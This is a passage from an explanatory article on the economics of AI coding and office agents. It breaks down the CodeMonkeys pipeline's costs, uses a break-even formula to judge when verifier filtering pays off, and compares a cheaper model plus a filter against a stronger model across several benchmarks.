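1. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, read every Python file outside the test folders and marked the relevant ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked these, and up to 128,000 tokens of the best went into the prompt. This happened once per issue.
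2. Claude wrote a test that reproduced the bug, then edited the code and ran the test before and after the edit. It could revise its work over up to eight rounds. Ten separate attempts gave ten edits and ten tests.
3. The system ran every test on every edit and kept the three edits that passed the most. Claude wrote further tests to distinguish between these three and chose one.

| Stage | Cost | Share of bill |
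|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant files | $334.02 | 14.6% |
| Ranking them | $19.92 | 0.9% |
| Writing tests | $439.99 | 19.2% |
| Writing edits | $1,366.02 | 59.6% |
| Choosing an edit | $131.95 | 5.8% |
| Total | $2,291.90 | 100% |

CodeMonkeys resolved 57.4% of the issues, at a cost of $4.58 per issue attempted, or $7.99 per issue resolved. Choosing one of the ten edits at random would have resolved 45.8%, and choosing a correct edit whenever there was one would have resolved 69.8%, so selection achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice.

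Most of the money went on producing candidates rather than judging them. A single attempt per issue would have resolved about 229 issues and cost about $535, counting the full cost of finding files and a tenth of the cost of writing tests and edits. Ten attempts with selection resolved 287, so each of the 58 extra issues cost about $30. The true cost per extra issue is probably lower, because the attempts share cached text, so a single attempt would have cost more than a tenth of what ten cost for tests and edits.

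A cheaper model would have reduced the bill considerably. On 100 of the issues, DeepSeek-V3 reached 87% of Claude's score at less than a tenth of the price per token.

### Current prices

*CliffCompaction* (2026) gives costs on the same benchmark for a newer system that reduces how much history the agent has to reread. Three runs per issue by the open model Kimi K2.6, followed by selection, resolved 76.4% of the issues for $264, or 53 cents per issue. One run by the stronger model Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 76.8% for about $375. The Kimi runs with selection therefore cost about 70% as much and resolved two fewer issues.

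Selecting among expensive runs was less cost-effective. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports the cost of its three-model experiment as about $590 in one place and $625 in another. The experiment resolved seven more issues than Opus 4.5 alone, at an added cost of $31 to $36 per extra issue.

The price of a run varies widely between models. *CFAgentBench* (2026) counted the tokens in 200 runs of construction-finance tasks, about 97% of which were input. At list prices, the same tokens would cost $0.78 to $2.98 on open models, about $35 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about $57 on Claude Opus 4.8. Caching can lower these costs because repeated runs of one task start with the same text.

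### What the bills leave out

The CodeMonkeys bill covers only the models, not the test runs, and running ten tests on ten edits can take as many as 100 runs per issue. Selection also requires copies of the environment, which someone has to build and keep accurate.

Users also wait longer. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), runs by seven models took between 53 and 204 seconds on average. Running several attempts at once saves time, but every attempt costs money even when the first is good. Retrying one at a time costs less but takes longer.

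Checking can take more compute than generating when a verifier compares individual actions in pairs. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) limits this compute by using steps' scores to choose which ones to verify further.

### When does a filter pay for itself?

Suppose a run costs $1 and a check costs $0.10. As in the earlier example, the agent is right half the time on every task (p = 0.5), and the verifier accepts 90% of right outputs (a = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2). It therefore accepts 55% of all outputs, and the filter needs 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.82 attempts on average.

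Each attempt costs $1.10 including its check, so a returned result costs $2.00. For an extra $1.00 per task, the filter cuts wrong results from 50% to 18%, or about 0.32 fewer errors per task. It pays for itself when an undetected error costs more than $1.00 / 0.318 ≈ $3.14. That cost should include the value of the correct result the user didn't get.

In general, let c be the cost of a run, v the cost of a check, and A the share of outputs the verifier accepts, which is pa + (1 − p)f. The break-even cost of an error is

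(v + c(1 − A)) / (p(1 − p)(a − f)).

Each correct result costs $2.00 without the filter and $2.44 with it, because the checks cost money and the filter throws away some good work. The filter's benefit comes entirely from the errors it prevents.

A weaker verifier raises the break-even point. With f at 0.8, the filter costs only $1.29 per result because it rarely retries, but 47% of its results are wrong, and it saves money only if an error costs more than $10. If a and f are equal, it never saves money.

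The table uses more realistic acceptance rates, taken from the harder tasks in *AgentHorizon*, where judges decided whether long desktop recordings satisfied an instruction. It keeps p at 0.5 and the price of a run at $1.

| Judge | Price per check | a | f | Cost per result | Wrong results | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $0.40 | 0.72 | 0.10 | $3.43 | 12% | $6.44 |
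| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.11 | 0.67 | 0.29 | $2.30 | 30% | $6.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.66 | 0.77 | 0.25 | $3.28 | 24% | $8.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.12 | 0.43 | 0.39 | $2.73 | 47% | $66 |

GPT-5.4 mini's checks cost about a quarter as much as GPT-5.5's, but GPT-5.5 is the better choice whenever errors cost enough to justify filtering with either model. Gemma 4 26B accepted slightly more wrong recordings than right ones, so filtering with it would make results worse even if its checks were free. These acceptance rates are only a rough guide to real agents, because Lù and colleagues created the wrong cases by pairing a person's recording with a similar but different instruction.

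In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a verifier that fetched only the evidence each criterion needed scored slightly higher than one that cost 6.9 times as much.

Human checks are worthwhile only when errors are much more expensive. If a person took 20 minutes per check at $20 an hour and was as accurate as the verifier in the first example, the break-even cost of an error would rise from $3.14 to about $41.

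All these figures assume that the agent has an even chance of success on every task. For Agent A from the first section, which always fails the same half of its tasks, the average cost rises to $3.36 and half the results are still wrong. A team should therefore measure how its agent's failures are distributed across tasks before paying for retries.

### Buying a stronger model

A stronger model doesn't need a verifier or extra copies of the environment. To match the filter in the first example, it would have to be right 82% of the time and cost no more than $2.00 per run.

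The better choice depends on the cost of an error. Suppose the stronger model costs $3 per run and is right 90% of the time. The table shows the cost of running each system plus the expected cost of its errors.

| Cost of one error | Cheap model | Cheap model with filter | Stronger model | Stronger model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.50 | $2.18 | $3.10 | $3.76 |
| $10 | $6.00 | $3.82 | $4.00 | $3.98 |
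| $100 | $51.00 | $20.18 | $13.00 | $6.14 |

When errors cost little, running the cheap model once is best. At $10 per error, filtering the cheap model's outputs is slightly better than the alternatives, and at $100, paying for both the stronger model and the filter is best. The last column assumes that the verifier catches the stronger model's mistakes as well as it catches the cheap model's, but Iyengar's results suggest this may be too optimistic.

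A better model can cost much more. On the 75 medical tasks in *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 38 for $136 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 43 for $354, so each extra success cost about $44. In *Claw-Eval*, Gemini 3 Flash solved 48.4% of tasks in all three trials at $0.05 per run, compared with 70.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 at $0.63. The price of one Opus run would pay for 12 Gemini runs, but the extra runs would help only with a good verifier to choose among them.

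The model that costs least per success may not be the cheapest for dependable work. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful run, at $0.127. But when the cost of the whole test is divided by the number of tasks solved in all 20 runs, GPT-5.4 is cheapest, at $6.80 per task, followed by GPT-6 Astra at $7.45. Astra ranked eighth by cost per successful run.

Teams can also cut costs by using a strong model for less of the work. In *Delegent* (2026), a frontier model that passed some of its work to a small model solved at least as many coding tasks as it did alone. On one benchmark, the frontier model's cost fell from $2.11 to $0.70 per task, and the small model added about $0.10. Cheaper runs make retries cheaper, so the savings can help pay for a filter.

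Even the best model available may make errors worth filtering out. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of 24 models on office tasks, the strongest failed 2.5% of tasks. With the $1 run and $0.10 check from the first example, a filter would reduce that to about 0.6% for an extra $0.25 per task. The filter would save money if an error cost more than about $13, as an email to the wrong customer easily could.
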